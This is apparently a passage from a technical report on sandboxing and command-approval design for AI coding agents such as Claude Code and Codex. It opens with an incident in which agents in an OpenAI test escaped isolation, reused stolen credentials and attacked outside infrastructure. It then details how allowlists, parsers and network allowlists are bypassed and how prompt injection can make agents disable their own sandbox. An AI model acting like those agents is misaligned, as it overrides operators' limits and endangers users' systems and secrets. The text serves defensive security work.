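The credentials should allow as little as possible. A short-lived login for each session, good only for downloading packages, would let the operator see what each session did and cut one off without disturbing the others. OpenAI's shared login made many of its runs indistinguishable in Artifactory. Operators also need to remove old credentials after a break-in. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access.

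The service should not make outside requests on an agent's behalf. This is the hardest requirement to meet, because a caching proxy exists to fetch packages from the internet. One solution is to split the job between two servers. The first, which agents cannot reach, downloads approved packages in advance. The second serves those copies to agents and has no route to the internet or to other internal systems, so an agent that takes it over still cannot reach them. The drawback is that packages outside the collection are unavailable until someone adds them, which would be a nuisance in a general-purpose product like ChatGPT.

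Finally, someone has to watch the service and have the authority to stop the agents. On 27 June, OpenAI's alert worked and its staff correctly identified what the agents were doing. A rule to stop a run whenever an unexpected network route appears would have ended that test almost two weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face.

### An ordinary isolation failure or a new kind of threat

In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, security engineer Horatau (2026) argues that OpenAI made a familiar mistake by putting agents in separate containers but giving them all access to one shared service with an internet connection. Browser makers have long assumed that attackers will eventually break a sandbox, so they add further barriers and monitoring to limit the damage. Horatau thinks OpenAI should have done the same, particularly when testing models trained to find security flaws. Jason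 Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents didn't need a caching proxy.

OpenAI puts more weight on what the models could do, and calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents carrying out an unauthorised attack. The agents found new flaws, shared them and combined them with stolen credentials, without a person directing each step. OpenAI therefore wants other organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks are limited by how much human attackers can keep track of and coordinate.

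Horatau's explanation of how the incident began is stronger. The message board required only a shared place to write, not special hacking skill, and a read-only service with separate sessions would have prevented it. But the design might have lasted much longer with weaker models, because they would have been less likely to discover new flaws in Artifactory. OpenAI's repairs in early July might also have been adequate against a slower attacker.

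The two sides mostly agree about the remedy. OpenAI says that basic measures such as isolation and minimal privileges matter as much as ever, but that no single one should be trusted completely. It also found in early experiments that the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But that reduction depends on how the model behaves, and a package service has to stay secure even when an agent misbehaves.

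## Bash and the lists of commands an agent may run unasked

Bash is a shell, a program that reads lines of text and runs the programs they name. An agent with a Bash tool can run nearly every command-line program on the machine. Adding Bash to ChatGPT's container changed little, because OpenAI's limits applied to both Bash and Python. On a developer's laptop, commands normally run under the developer's account, where they can reach saved keys and unfinished work. Many harnesses therefore ask the user before running any command that isn't on a list of allowed commands.

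### Why harnesses don't ask about everything

To understand an unfamiliar project, an agent may need dozens of commands that list folders, search files and read the Git history. Asking the user about each one would soon lead to approval fatigue. The developers of agents could write their own search and history functions, but existing programs such as `find`, `grep` and `git` are faster and better tested. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, which the security firm published in October 2025, gives these as reasons why so many agents use them. (RCE stands for remote code execution, in which an attacker runs code on someone else's computer.)

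*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) includes a typical set of rules. Its harness runs 13 commands without approval, including `ls`, `cat`, `git log` and `git branch`. It blocks six by default, including `sudo` and `git push`, and requires approval for everything else.

Claude Code has a similar built-in list. Users can't remove commands from it, but they can add rules that make Claude Code ask before running them or refuse to run them. They can also permit further commands, often by choosing "don't ask again" at a prompt. Anthropic explains that the rule `git log *` permits only `git log` commands, while `git *` permits every Git command, including those that upload or delete things. Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the new rule would permit.

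Getting these checks right has proved difficult. *ParseGap* (2026) counted 171 public security advisories between July 2025 and October 2026 about bypasses of shell approval in coding agents. Of these, 113 concerned OpenClaw and the other 58 concerned ten mainstream agents, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor. The counts partly reflect how closely people examined each product, so they are a poor way to rank the agents.

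### How Bash reads a line

Suppose Ana's agent wants to combine her notes into one file:

```bash
cat "$HOME"/notes/*.txt > all.txt
```

The line begins with `cat`, which prints files and is on both lists. GNU's *Shell Operation*, part of the Bash manual, describes the stages between reading a line and running it:

| Stage | What Bash does with Ana's line |
|---|---|
| Splitting | Separates the words `cat`, `"$HOME"/notes/*.txt` and `all.txt` from the operator `>` |
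| Parsing | Identifies one command with a redirection |
| Expansion | Replaces `$HOME` with `/home/ana`, and the wildcard pattern with the matching files, `april.txt` and `march.txt` |
| Quote removal | Drops the quotation marks |
| Redirection | Opens `all.txt` for the output, creating the file or emptying an existing one |
| Execution | Starts `cat` with the paths of the two notes |

In `cat notes.txt > all.txt`, Bash opens `all.txt` itself and erases its contents before `cat` starts. `cat` never receives that file name, so a harness that approves the line because `cat` only reads files has approved a write. Claude Code avoids this mistake by checking the file after `>` against its rules for editing files. The check has to be careful because the file name can contain variables. According to GNU, Bash also treats some special file names as requests to open a network connection.

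Redirection is only one way for the text to mislead. These two lines are also harmless:

```bash
$EDITOR notes.txt
mkdir "$(date +%Y-%m)"
```

The first command opens Ana's notes in her preferred text editor. The editor's name isn't in the line because, according to the *Bash Reference Manual*, Bash takes the command's name from the first word that remains after expansion. The second command creates a folder named after the current month. Bash runs `date`, puts its output into the line and then runs `mkdir`. A harness that looks only at the first word would check `mkdir` but miss `date`.

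A check on a command's text can also be too strict. A filter that searches for `sudo` would block `echo "ask before using sudo"`, which only prints a sentence. A rule that compares text has to treat `cat notes.txt` and `cat "notes.txt"` as the same command. Bash removes the quotation marks after all other expansions, as GNU's *Shell Expansions* explains, so `cat` never receives them.

### What familiar commands can do

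Even when Bash leaves a command line unchanged, a program's name may not reveal what it will do. `find` normally lists files, but GNU's *Security Considerations for find* points out that its `-exec` action starts another program and its `-delete` action deletes files. GNU also assumes that the command line is "trusted" and expresses what the user intended. That is reasonable when the user types the command, but not when a model writes it after reading a stranger's README file.

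Git can delete branches, write its output to a file and start other programs, including hooks, which it runs automatically at certain points. Anthropic therefore makes Claude Code ask before running a command that changes folders and then runs Git, even if neither part would need approval on its own. Git's settings can also specify programs to run, and a command-line option can change those settings for a single command.

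OpenAI's fix for unsafe approval of Git commands in Codex covered branch deletion, options that write files, changes to settings and some kinds of push. OpenAI's restrictions applied to four of the 13 commands on the harness study's list (`git branch`, `git diff`, `git log` and `git show`). A harness that checks only the start of these commands would let an agent use them to delete a branch or write a file.

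Search programs can have the same problem. According to *CVE-2025-54558* (2025), an entry in OSV's public vulnerability database, early versions of Codex CLI automatically approved the search program `rg` (ripgrep), even with options that can make it start another program.

Test runners are harder to restrict because they are meant to run the project's code. A harness can refuse the `go test` option that starts Go tests through another program, but the tests are ordinary Go code, which the agent may be able to edit.

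### Search text that begins with a hyphen

Ana asks where her project's README file mentions the `--help` option. The harness puts her search text into a `grep` command:

```bash
grep --help README.md
```

`grep` prints its usage instructions instead of searching the file. This is a harmless case of argument injection, in which a program treats input data as one of its options. With a different program, the option might write a file or run another program, and the data might come from a stranger.

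Quotation marks don't help, because Bash removes them before `grep` starts. Starting `grep` without Bash doesn't help either, because `grep` itself decides what counts as an option. The repair is to add two hyphens before the search text:

```bash
grep -- --help README.md
```

The separator `--` marks the end of the options, so `grep` now searches README.md for the text `--help`. According to Bash Hackers Wiki's *End of Options*, the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems specifies this convention for every utility except `echo` and `test`. A developer should still test each program. The harness has to add the separator itself, since a hijacked model could leave it out.

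Because file names can begin with a hyphen, a wildcard such as `*` can expand into an option that appears nowhere in the proposed command. For this reason, Claude Code asks for permission before running commands such as `find`, `sort`, `sed` and `git` with unquoted wildcards.

The separator does not limit which file the command reads. If the model can choose the file as well as the search text, the harness must also check that the file is inside the project. UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of lecture slides, recommends resolving symbolic links in the path before making this check.

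### Four designs for a shell tool

The simplest design checks the text of each command against lists of permitted or forbidden patterns. This can prevent accidents, such as a model deleting a folder with the most obvious command. The instructor who wrote the UT Austin slides lets Claude Code run any Bash command except those that match about 20 patterns for well-known disasters. But the instructor keeps important work backed up in Git, reviews the agent's changes, and tells students not to start with such loose settings.

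Text matching is much weaker against someone trying to get around it. In its audit, Trail of Bits found that an attacker could run code despite the approval checks in three popular agents. Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, a June 2026 survey, found command filtering insufficient in ten of eleven open-source agents. The ten include agents that had no filter or relied on a container that users could turn off.

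A better design parses the command as Bash does before checking it. OpenAI's *Rules* describes a cautious version of this in Codex. If a line consists of plain words joined by simple operators, Codex splits it into separate commands and checks each one, so `git add . && git status` is checked as two commands. If the line contains a variable, wildcard or redirection, Codex doesn't interpret it and applies its rules to the whole script as one unit.

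A rule that permits `git add` therefore can't approve a more complicated script that starts with `git add`. But such a script could also contain a push that a rule forbidding `git push` won't match, in which case Codex's other settings determine what happens. An operator who wants to prevent pushes should also withhold the credentials they require.

Continue, the eleventh agent in Adversa AI's survey, also parses commands before judging them. It splits the line into words roughly as Bash would, asks the user for approval if it finds a variable, and examines commands nested inside other commands. It also asks before a command sends output to a program that could run it as code, and always blocks certain destructive commands. None of Adversa AI's 21 test cases got past these checks without a prompt, but Adversa AI acknowledges that some nested commands and many harmful options still could.

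Continue also asks before running harmless commands, including ones that mention `$HOME` or create a folder named after the month. Its command-line version has an automatic mode that skips these questions, and in that mode 18 of 24 test commands ran or would have run. The other six were on the list of commands that Continue always blocks.

A third option is to give the model a narrow function for each task instead of a shell. The function builds the list of arguments and starts the program directly. A search function in Python might look like this:

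```python
def search(text):
    command = ["rg", "--no-config", "--fixed-strings",
               "--", text, "."]
    return subprocess.run(command, cwd=PROJECT, shell=False,
                          capture_output=True, timeout=30)
```

The model supplies only `text`. Python passes it to `rg` as a single argument, so no shell interprets characters such as `>` and `$`. The separator stops `rg` from reading the text as an option, and `--no-config` makes it ignore a settings file that could add options. The developer has also fixed the folder and set a time limit.

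With this function, the model can't turn a search into a deletion unless the function or `rg` has a flaw. But an agent with only this function can't count files or run tests, so every new task needs more code and more checking. Separate functions can also be dangerous together, as a Git server and a file-writing tool were.

Finally, the harness can let the model run any command inside a sandbox. The user no longer needs to judge each command, but the agent can still damage files the sandbox lets it change.

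| Design | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matching text | The line contains or lacks certain text | Which programs will run, and with which arguments |
| Parsing first | Which programs and arguments a simple line contains, if the parser agrees with Bash | What the options do, and which code or settings the programs load |
| Narrow functions | A particular program runs with options the developer chose | Flaws in the function or program, and harmful combinations of functions |
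| Sandbox | Limits on files and connections apply to every command inside | Harmful use of anything the sandbox permits |

The guarantee for narrow functions also depends on the developer writing them correctly. For example, a function that omits the `--` separator may let the model pass options to the command.

### Why parsing isn't enough

A developer might object that the known failures come from bad parsers. If the harness interpreted every line exactly as Bash does and asked the user about anything uncertain, it would identify the programs about to run and their arguments.

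Agents already have difficulty parsing commands the way Bash does. All eight production agents in the *ParseGap* study parse the command with their own software and then pass the original text to a shell, which parses it again. Six of the eight could approve a command as read-only that Bash then executed as a file write.

The same study presents a fix called ShellPlan. It accepts only a small subset of Bash syntax, parses each line once and starts the resulting programs directly, so no shell can later interpret the line differently. ShellPlan is the best argument for parsing, but it also checks arguments against a list of permitted uses and inspects the settings of Git repositories, because correct parsing alone cannot establish whether an option is safe.

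*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial assistant for fixing bugs in GitHub projects that could run only commands on an allowlist. Its developers had banned redirection and some dangerous options, and used a Bash parser to check each line. The IBM researchers still ran their own code through other features of the permitted programs.

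That failure was partly due to an ordinary bug. The harness skipped its list of forbidden patterns whenever a command matched the allowlist. Checking the forbidden patterns first would still have missed the options that weren't on that list. The developers had also based the allowlist on commands that agents often used in benchmark tests, which shows how useful a command is rather than how safe.

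Trail of Bits argues that a list of commands an agent may run unasked will never be complete. Common utilities have hundreds of options between them, some of which are dangerous only in combination, and new versions can add more options. Anthropic is still extending Claude Code's checks. For example, version 2.1.269 began checking which files the `tee` command writes, and version 2.1.290 extended a check on `ps`, which can print environment variables as well as running processes. Anthropic warns that rules meant to restrict a command's arguments are "fragile".

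This argument is strongest against lists of forbidden options. A developer can permit three options of `rg` and refuse the rest without knowing every option. ShellPlan and narrow functions both work this way, so a careful parser with a short list of permitted options can be useful.

But a list of permitted options only helps when the command determines what the program does. `npm test` has no suspicious option, but it runs whatever test command the project defines. To predict its effects, a harness would have to analyse the project's code as well as the command. A sandbox can limit those effects without that analysis.

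### Which design to choose

Trail of Bits ranks sandboxing first, narrow functions second and lists of safe commands last. It advises developers who can't use a sandbox to write narrow functions with argument separators. If they must use a list without such functions, it advises making the list much shorter. It also recommends logging every command, regularly testing for argument injection, and asking the user when a series of tool calls looks suspicious.

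Adversa AI prefers a filter like Continue's for agents that work directly on a developer's computer. It points out that a container doesn't protect the files and keys placed inside it, and that people often turn containers off in automated systems. Both are good reasons to configure a sandbox carefully, but a filter still can't replace one. Continue's filter also became much weaker in automatic mode, when no person was there to answer its prompts.

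As a temporary measure, Adversa AI suggests starting the agent with a different home folder, so that programs looking for keys in the usual place won't find them. This can reduce accidental exposure, but a program that knows the old folder's full path can still open it, because changing the `HOME` variable doesn't remove permission to read it. To prevent this, the operating system has to deny access, or the operator has to keep the keys off that machine.

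Trail of Bits' order is better for an agent that needs a general shell. Ordinary commands should run in a sandbox, and the harness should ask before the agent acts outside it. Narrow functions suit an agent with a few predictable tasks, and they can run inside a sandbox too.

A list of approved commands still matters after the developer adds a sandbox. In Codex, a rule marked `allow` lets matching commands run outside the sandbox without asking. Codex may suggest such a rule when it requests permission, and OpenAI tells users to review it carefully. Allowing `git status` exposes much less than allowing every command that begins with `git`. A rule for a test runner would let code that the agent can edit run outside the sandbox, so tests should normally stay inside it.

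## Codex and Claude Code: operating-system sandboxes around the shell

Codex and Claude Code can both run shell commands inside a sandbox that the operating system enforces. Codex does this by default, while Claude Code users have to turn it on.

The limits apply to any language because they act on system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. Ruby opens a file with `File.read` and Python with `open`, but both make the same kind of system call, and the kernel checks it the same way. The limits also apply to any program that Ruby starts.

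### Linux: bubblewrap, seccomp and Landlock

On Linux, both agents use bubblewrap, a program that sets up namespaces. A namespace gives a group of processes its own view of a system resource such as the disk, the network or the list of running processes. Containers use the same kernel feature, but bubblewrap needs no administrator rights and can build a new sandbox for every command.

OpenOxide's *Platform Isolation*, a set of notes on Codex's source code, describes how Codex builds a command's view of the disk. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, found that Codex also gives commands a separate network namespace. For a project in `/home/ana/project`, the main options look roughly like this:

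```bash
bwrap --ro-bind / / \
  --bind /home/ana/project /home/ana/project \
  --ro-bind /home/ana/project/.git /home/ana/project/.git \
  --unshare-net \
  bash -c "ruby report.rb"
```

The first option makes the whole disk visible to the command but read-only. The second makes the project writable again, and the third makes the project's `.git` folder read-only. The order matters because each later option overrides part of the one before it. `--unshare-net` then gives the command its own network with no outside connection.

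Operators can also set rules for individual paths, and the rule for the narrowest path takes precedence, according to *Codex CLI Split Permissions* (2026). For example, an operator can make a project writable, hide its `secrets` folder and still let commands read one folder of public keys inside `secrets`.

Seccomp, another kernel feature, checks each system call against a filter and can refuse it. The filter can identify the call but can't look up the file name that goes with it, so seccomp suits rules about types of system call rather than particular folders. Docker's default filter blocks about 44 system calls, according to Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*.

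Codex uses a seccomp filter by default. In Claude Code the filter is optional and blocks Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. Many of these sockets appear as files, so removing the network doesn't block them. Docker's background service listens on one, so the filter is worth installing.

Landlock lets a program give up access to files for itself and its child processes, without creating a new view of the disk. Codex keeps it as a fallback for machines where bubblewrap can't create namespaces, such as some containers. A Landlock rule grants access to a folder and everything beneath it, so Landlock is poorly suited to protecting `.git` inside a writable project. OpenAI says Codex won't run a command when the fallback can't enforce the chosen rules.

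### macOS: Seatbelt

macOS has a built-in sandbox called Seatbelt. Codex writes a profile, which is a list of permitted and forbidden operations, and passes it to Apple's `sandbox-exec` program along with the command. The kernel then checks the command's operations against the profile.

Seatbelt checks each write when it happens, so a rule can protect files that didn't exist when the command started. Bubblewrap builds its view of the disk before the command starts, which makes such files harder to protect. When Claude Code needs to block writes to a missing file on Linux, it puts an empty read-only file at that path while the command runs. These placeholders sometimes remain afterward and confuse the user.

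Neither mechanism exists on Windows. Codex has a separate sandbox there, and Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless the user installs a Linux environment.

### The proxy

Commands such as `npm install` need some network access. Claude Code provides it through a proxy that runs on the user's machine, outside the sandbox. On Linux, a relay program carries traffic from the sandbox to the proxy, and the command has no other route out. On macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks connections to anything except the proxy.

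Claude Code sets environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY` to point programs to a proxy. The proxy compares each requested hostname with the lists of allowed and denied domains. The allowlist starts empty. When a command needs a new domain, Claude Code normally requests approval from the user, or from a reviewing model in automatic mode.

Programs can ignore the variables, but they have no other connection. Plain `ssh` and most database drivers therefore fail even when their host is on the allowlist.

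The proxy also looks up each allowed domain's IP address. It refuses a domain that resolves only to the user's own machine or to a cloud provider's metadata service, which can hand out credentials. Without this check, whoever controls an allowed domain could point it at a private service. Claude Code added the check in version 2.1.284.

Codex gives commands no network access by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes one setting that turns the network on and another, `network_proxy`, that restricts it to chosen domains. An operator who changes only the first gives commands unrestricted network access.

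### One Ruby script, three attempts

Suppose Ana's agent starts `ruby report.rb` from Bash. The script tries to read Ana's private SSH key, then write a file in her home folder, then contact `stats.example.net`, which isn't on any list. If an attempt fails, the script continues.

| Attempt | Claude Code with the sandbox on | Codex with default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Read `~/.ssh/id_ed25519` | Succeeds | Succeeds |
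| Write `~/notes.txt` | Bubblewrap's read-only view or Seatbelt blocks it | Bubblewrap's read-only view or Seatbelt blocks it |
| Contact `stats.example.net` | The proxy waits for a decision or refuses | The network namespace or Seatbelt blocks it |

As the first row shows, both agents let commands read nearly the whole disk by default, and Anthropic warns that this includes files containing credentials. Claude Code has no built-in list of secret files to protect. To protect `~/.ssh`, Ana has to deny access to it in Claude Code's sandbox settings or in a Codex permission profile, a newer kind of configuration still in beta. Bubblewrap or Seatbelt then blocks the read.

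The blocked write gives Ruby the error "Read-only file system" on Linux or "Operation not permitted" on macOS. In the third attempt, the result in Claude Code depends on whether the Ruby library uses the proxy. If it does, the connection waits while Ana decides, unless the `strictAllowlist` setting is on, in which case the proxy rejects the connection without prompting her. If the library tries to connect directly, Linux typically reports that the network is unreachable.

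Claude may then ask to retry the script outside the sandbox, which normally needs Ana's approval. But if Ana has already approved all commands matching `ruby *`, Claude Code applies that approval to the retry, and the script runs with Ana's full access, so all three attempts can succeed. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` disables these retries.

A model shouldn't be able to turn off its own sandbox without approval. The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026) reports that text from an attacker could make an agent do this. DeepSeek's developers have fixed the flaw.

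If a script needs a credential, Claude Code can give it a placeholder instead of the real key. When the script sends a request to an approved host, the proxy swaps in the real value. Code in the sandbox can still use the credential at that host, but can't copy it and send it elsewhere. The proxy must decrypt the traffic to make the swap. On macOS, placeholders work only for environment variables, and Claude Code blocks access to credential files instead.

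### Why file and network limits need each other

Under the default settings, Ana's key stays private only because the script can't send it anywhere. For this reason, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* calls for both file and network limits.

Claude Code still lets users turn off the file limits while keeping the network limits. A hijacked command could then edit Claude Code's settings or Bash's startup file. The next command, or the next terminal the user opens, might run with the attacker's changes and without the network limits.

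Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% among its own staff. Developers who see fewer prompts are more likely to read them, so this could improve security as well as convenience, but the figure doesn't measure attacks prevented. To get fewer prompts, users also need to choose the sandbox's auto-allow mode, which runs most sandboxed commands without asking. The other mode keeps the usual prompts.

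### Codex's defaults and protected folders

In Codex's default mode, `workspace-write`, commands can change files in the current folder and in temporary folders such as `/tmp`, and Codex asks before going further. It recommends a read-only mode for folders without version control, where the agent's changes are harder to undo.

Within a writable project, Codex keeps `.git` read-only, along with `.codex` and `.agents` if they exist. A command that edited Git's hooks or the Codex settings in `.codex` could affect what happens later outside the sandbox.

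Claude Code protects its own settings and several other files that programs load automatically, including shell startup files and the settings folders of two code editors. Commands can change most of the `.git` folder, so `git commit` works, but they can't change the hooks or configuration. In Codex, a commit has to run outside the sandbox because it writes to `.git`.

No fixed list can include every file that another program might later trust. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports this problem in several agents.

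### What Claude Code's sandbox leaves out

Claude Code's sandbox covers only the shell, so the built-in file and web tools follow permission rules instead. If Ana blocks `~/.ssh` only in the sandbox settings, the Ruby script can't read the key, but Claude's `Read` tool still might. A permission rule that denies `Read` access to the folder is better because Claude Code also applies it to sandboxed commands.

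Local MCP servers and hooks run with the user's full access. Hooks are commands the user has told Claude Code to run at certain moments, such as after every edit. Commands the user types into Claude Code usually run outside the sandbox as well.

The sandbox may also fail to start. On Linux, for example, bubblewrap may be missing, or Ubuntu's security settings may stop it from creating namespaces. By default, Claude Code then runs commands without the sandbox, under its ordinary permission rules. An organisation that relies on the sandbox should set `failIfUnavailable`, which makes Claude Code exit instead. Codex has a safer default, since it refuses to run a command if it can't enforce the selected policy.

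Users can test the sandbox by asking Claude to create a file in their home folder, which should fail. Typing the command themselves doesn't test it, because the command would normally run outside the sandbox.

The operator can cover the other tools too by running the whole Claude Code process inside a boundary. Anthropic's sandbox runtime does this with the same bubblewrap and Seatbelt mechanisms, and a container or virtual machine also works. Anthropic says the shell sandbox alone is not enough for fully unattended work, and that anyone who turns off permission prompts should always enclose the whole process.

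A sandbox that encloses everything must still let Claude Code write to its own configuration folder, so a hijacked session could leave a hook there that runs the next time someone starts Claude Code, perhaps without the sandbox. The runtime blocks some of these writes, and the operator has to deny the rest. On Linux, the runtime also can't protect repositories that the agent creates during the session, so Anthropic advises reviewing them afterwards.

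Unlike a virtual machine, the runtime shares the host's kernel. In a container, the operator can remove the network and provide only a socket to a proxy on the host.

Codex's sandbox may not work in a container that restricts namespaces. In that case, OpenAI suggests turning the sandbox off and relying on the container for isolation. A malicious project could still steal anything it can send out of the container, including the Codex login, so OpenAI recommends this only for trusted projects.

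### Eight of eleven agents have no sandbox of their own

Barbaste and colleagues compared the source code of eleven agents in July 2026. Only three came with an operating-system sandbox:

| How the agent confines commands | Agents |
|---|---|
| Built-in sandbox for Linux, macOS and Windows | Codex, Gemini CLI |
| Optional sandbox | Claude Code |
| Containers or other separate environments | OpenHands, Mini-SWE-Agent, Hermes |
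| No confinement | Aider, Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, OpenClaw, Pi |

The third group can be well isolated, depending on the setup. Hermes can run commands in six places, including the user's own machine without a sandbox. Mistral Vibe can work in a separate copy of the project, but this doesn't prevent a command from reading or changing files elsewhere.

A built-in sandbox takes thousands of lines of code, but some large projects, such as Hermes and OpenCode, don't have one. Hermes instead scans text for prompt injection and checks for dangerous commands, while OpenCode parses commands to decide which ones need approval. Both approaches depend on recognising harm in advance.

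Pi, a deliberately small agent, leaves out a sandbox because, according to its documentation, a partial one inside its own process "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". The worry is reasonable, since a user who turns on Claude Code's sandbox could easily and wrongly assume that it covers MCP servers. But the argument applies less well to bubblewrap and Seatbelt, whose restrictions the kernel enforces from outside the process. Pi's built-in tools run with the user's full permissions unless the user installs extra protection.

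Pi has extensions that add Anthropic's runtime or a small virtual machine. Omnigent, a Databricks program that runs other companies' agents, puts one operating-system sandbox around all of them. Users of the other agents can sandbox the process themselves.

### What a domain allowlist can't stop

A domain allowlist limits where a program can connect, but not what it sends or what the server does next. An attacker may have an account on an allowed site, such as github.com.

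The host name can also be misleading. Encryption hides web requests, so Claude Code's proxy by default relies on the host name that the program gives before encryption begins. Large hosting networks serve many sites from the same machines, so a program can sometimes name an allowed site and have its encrypted request delivered to another, a technique called domain fronting. The proxy can't detect the mismatch, though many hosting providers reject such requests.

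Vercel Sandbox, a service that runs code in small virtual machines, has the same limitation. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* recommends allowing narrow host names that don't share machines with other sites. For stronger control, a proxy can decrypt each request, check it and re-encrypt it. The sandbox must then trust the proxy's certificate, and the operator must run a proxy that can read everything passing through it.

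Programs can also send data out through DNS lookups. Vercel filters these lookups when an operator lists domains, but not when the operator lists only IP addresses. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) describes other network failures, including an empty allowlist that lets everything through and a trusted package service that becomes a relay. None of these failures requires the code to break out of the virtual machine. OpenAI's agents used a package-service relay of this kind in July.

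Vercel runs its firewall outside the virtual machine, where code in the sandbox can't turn it off. In October 2026, the security startup AIR announced a flaw that still let this code send data past the firewall. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) explains that the code could exploit the way servers handle digital certificates to make an approved server send data to an attacker's server. The firewall detected only a connection to a permitted destination.

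Vercel had no fix when the report came out, and AIR's technical chief, Niv Hoffman, called the leak very hard to patch. AIR had found no evidence that anyone had exploited it, but couldn't rule it out. Allowlists still help, since an attacker needs an approved server that behaves in a way that allows the leak, but the flaw is a reason not to rely on an allowlist alone to protect valuable secrets.

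An operator can avoid much of this risk by limiting when the network is available. In Codex's cloud version, a setup phase can download packages and use secrets. Before the agent starts, Codex removes the secrets and, by default, turns off internet access. Operators using Vercel can also install packages first, then block all traffic before running untrusted code. This is harder for an agent that must search the web or call an outside service throughout its task.

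### Tools that push users to make exceptions

Some common tools don't work in Claude Code's sandbox. A developer who wants a build to finish may loosen the sandbox to get past the error, and the cost varies greatly:

| Tool or task | Possible exception | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Docker | Run chosen `docker` commands outside | Those commands get the user's full access |
| `gh`, `gcloud` or `terraform` on macOS | Run the tool outside | Full access, including the tool's saved login |
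| Database client | Run the script that uses it outside | Full access for a script that Claude may be able to edit |
| Local test server on macOS | Allow local connections | Access to every network service on the machine, some of which may need no password |
| Opening apps on macOS | Allow Apple Events | Commands can start other apps outside the sandbox |
| Rootless Podman on Linux | Run `podman` outside | Those commands get the user's full access |
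| Chromium's own sandbox on Linux | Allow nested user namespaces | Sandboxed code may be able to escape |

Exempting even one command can give an agent broad access. Suppose Ana lets only `docker compose` run outside the sandbox. That command follows instructions in a project file that Claude can edit, so a hijacked agent could change the instructions and then run the command to carry them out with Ana's access.

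Claude Code limits these exceptions. A line with several commands can run outside the sandbox only if every command matches an exception. A line that redirects output to a file stays in the sandbox. Excluded commands still go through the normal permission rules, so they may produce a prompt.

Many problems can be solved without taking the command out of the sandbox. If `npm` or `kubectl` needs to write to one more folder, the user can make that folder writable. The JavaScript test runner Jest can hang because it uses a file-watching program that doesn't work in the sandbox, but the option `--no-watchman` fixes this. Chromium can start with its own sandbox turned off. Claude Code's sandbox still confines it, but the browser is less well protected against hostile web pages.

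By default, a project's Claude Code settings file can exempt commands from the sandbox, so a developer who downloads a stranger's project may also receive the stranger's exemptions. Since version 2.1.285, an administrator can prevent this by requiring the sandbox through the organisation's settings. Claude Code then ignores project settings that loosen the sandbox but still accepts rules that make it stricter.

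## PowerShell and agents on Windows

PowerShell is Microsoft's command shell and scripting language. It also runs on macOS and Linux, and many of its commands look familiar to a Bash user. On Windows, for example, `ls` lists files and `rm` deletes them. But rules about the text of a command, such as a list of approved Bash commands, mostly don't carry over to PowerShell. A Linux sandbox applies the same limits to both shells.

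### One file listing, five spellings

PowerShell's own commands, called cmdlets, have names such as `Get-ChildItem`, which lists the contents of a folder. Suppose Ana's agent wants to list everything in her `notes` folder, including its subfolders. On Windows, these five lines do the same thing:

```powershell
Get-ChildItem -Path notes -Recurse
Get-ChildItem notes -Recurse
dir -Recurse notes
gci notes -r
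LS NOTES -REC
```

`dir`, `gci` and `ls` are aliases for `Get-ChildItem`. PowerShell ignores capitalisation and accepts a shortened parameter name as long as it is unambiguous. PowerShell Magazine's *#PSTip Argument disambiguation in PowerShell 3.0* (2013) uses `-r` for `-Recurse`, but shows that `-f` fails because it could mean either `-Filter` or `-Force`.

A rule that permits commands beginning with `ls` would match only the last of the five lines, or none if the rule is case-sensitive. The same command can also do different things in different shells. `ls -r notes` includes the subfolders in PowerShell on Windows, but lists the folder in reverse order in Bash. On macOS and Linux, PowerShell has no `ls` alias and runs the system's own `ls`, so the command does the same thing as in Bash.

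Failing to block one of a command's names does more harm when the command deletes files. `Remove-Item` has six aliases on Windows, including `del`, `rd` and `rm`, so a rule that blocks only `rm` misses the other five aliases and `Remove-Item` itself.

A checker's table of short forms could become wrong, because users can redefine aliases and new versions of PowerShell can add parameters that make old abbreviations ambiguous. Microsoft's *The Problem with PowerShell Positional Parameters* says the company doesn't guarantee that shortened names will keep working.

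### Objects, .NET and the registry

PowerShell commands pass each other structured records called objects, whereas Bash commands pass text. In `dir | sort LastAccessTime`, the second command reads each file's access time directly instead of looking for it in printed text. A checker has to consider piped commands together, because in `dir old | Remove-Item` the second command names no file and deletes whatever the first one passes to it.

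Microsoft built PowerShell on .NET, its programming platform, and scripts can call .NET directly. For example, `[System.Console]::WriteLine("Hello")` prints a word without using any cmdlet. Other .NET functions open files and network connections, so a list of permitted cmdlets doesn't limit what a script can do.

PowerShell also presents other kinds of data as drives. The registry, where Windows and many programs keep their settings, appears as the drives `HKLM:` and `HKCU:`. Microsoft's *about_Registry_Provider* shows how to browse it with `Get-ChildItem` and delete from it with `Remove-Item`. One example uses a single command to change how the Windows printing service starts. If an earlier command has changed the current location to a registry drive, `Remove-Item Contoso` deletes a registry key instead of a folder. A harness that checks whether a path is inside the project therefore has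 to know which drive the path refers to.

### PowerShell's own parser

PowerShell does make one part of checking easier. Its parser is available to other programs, and Microsoft's *Parser.ParseInput Method* documents a function that takes a command as text and returns a syntax tree, along with any errors. The function doesn't run the command. For `gci notes -r | sort LastAccessTime`, the tree looks roughly like this:

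```text
Pipeline
  Command: gci
    Argument: notes
    Parameter: r
  Command: sort
    Argument: LastAccessTime
```

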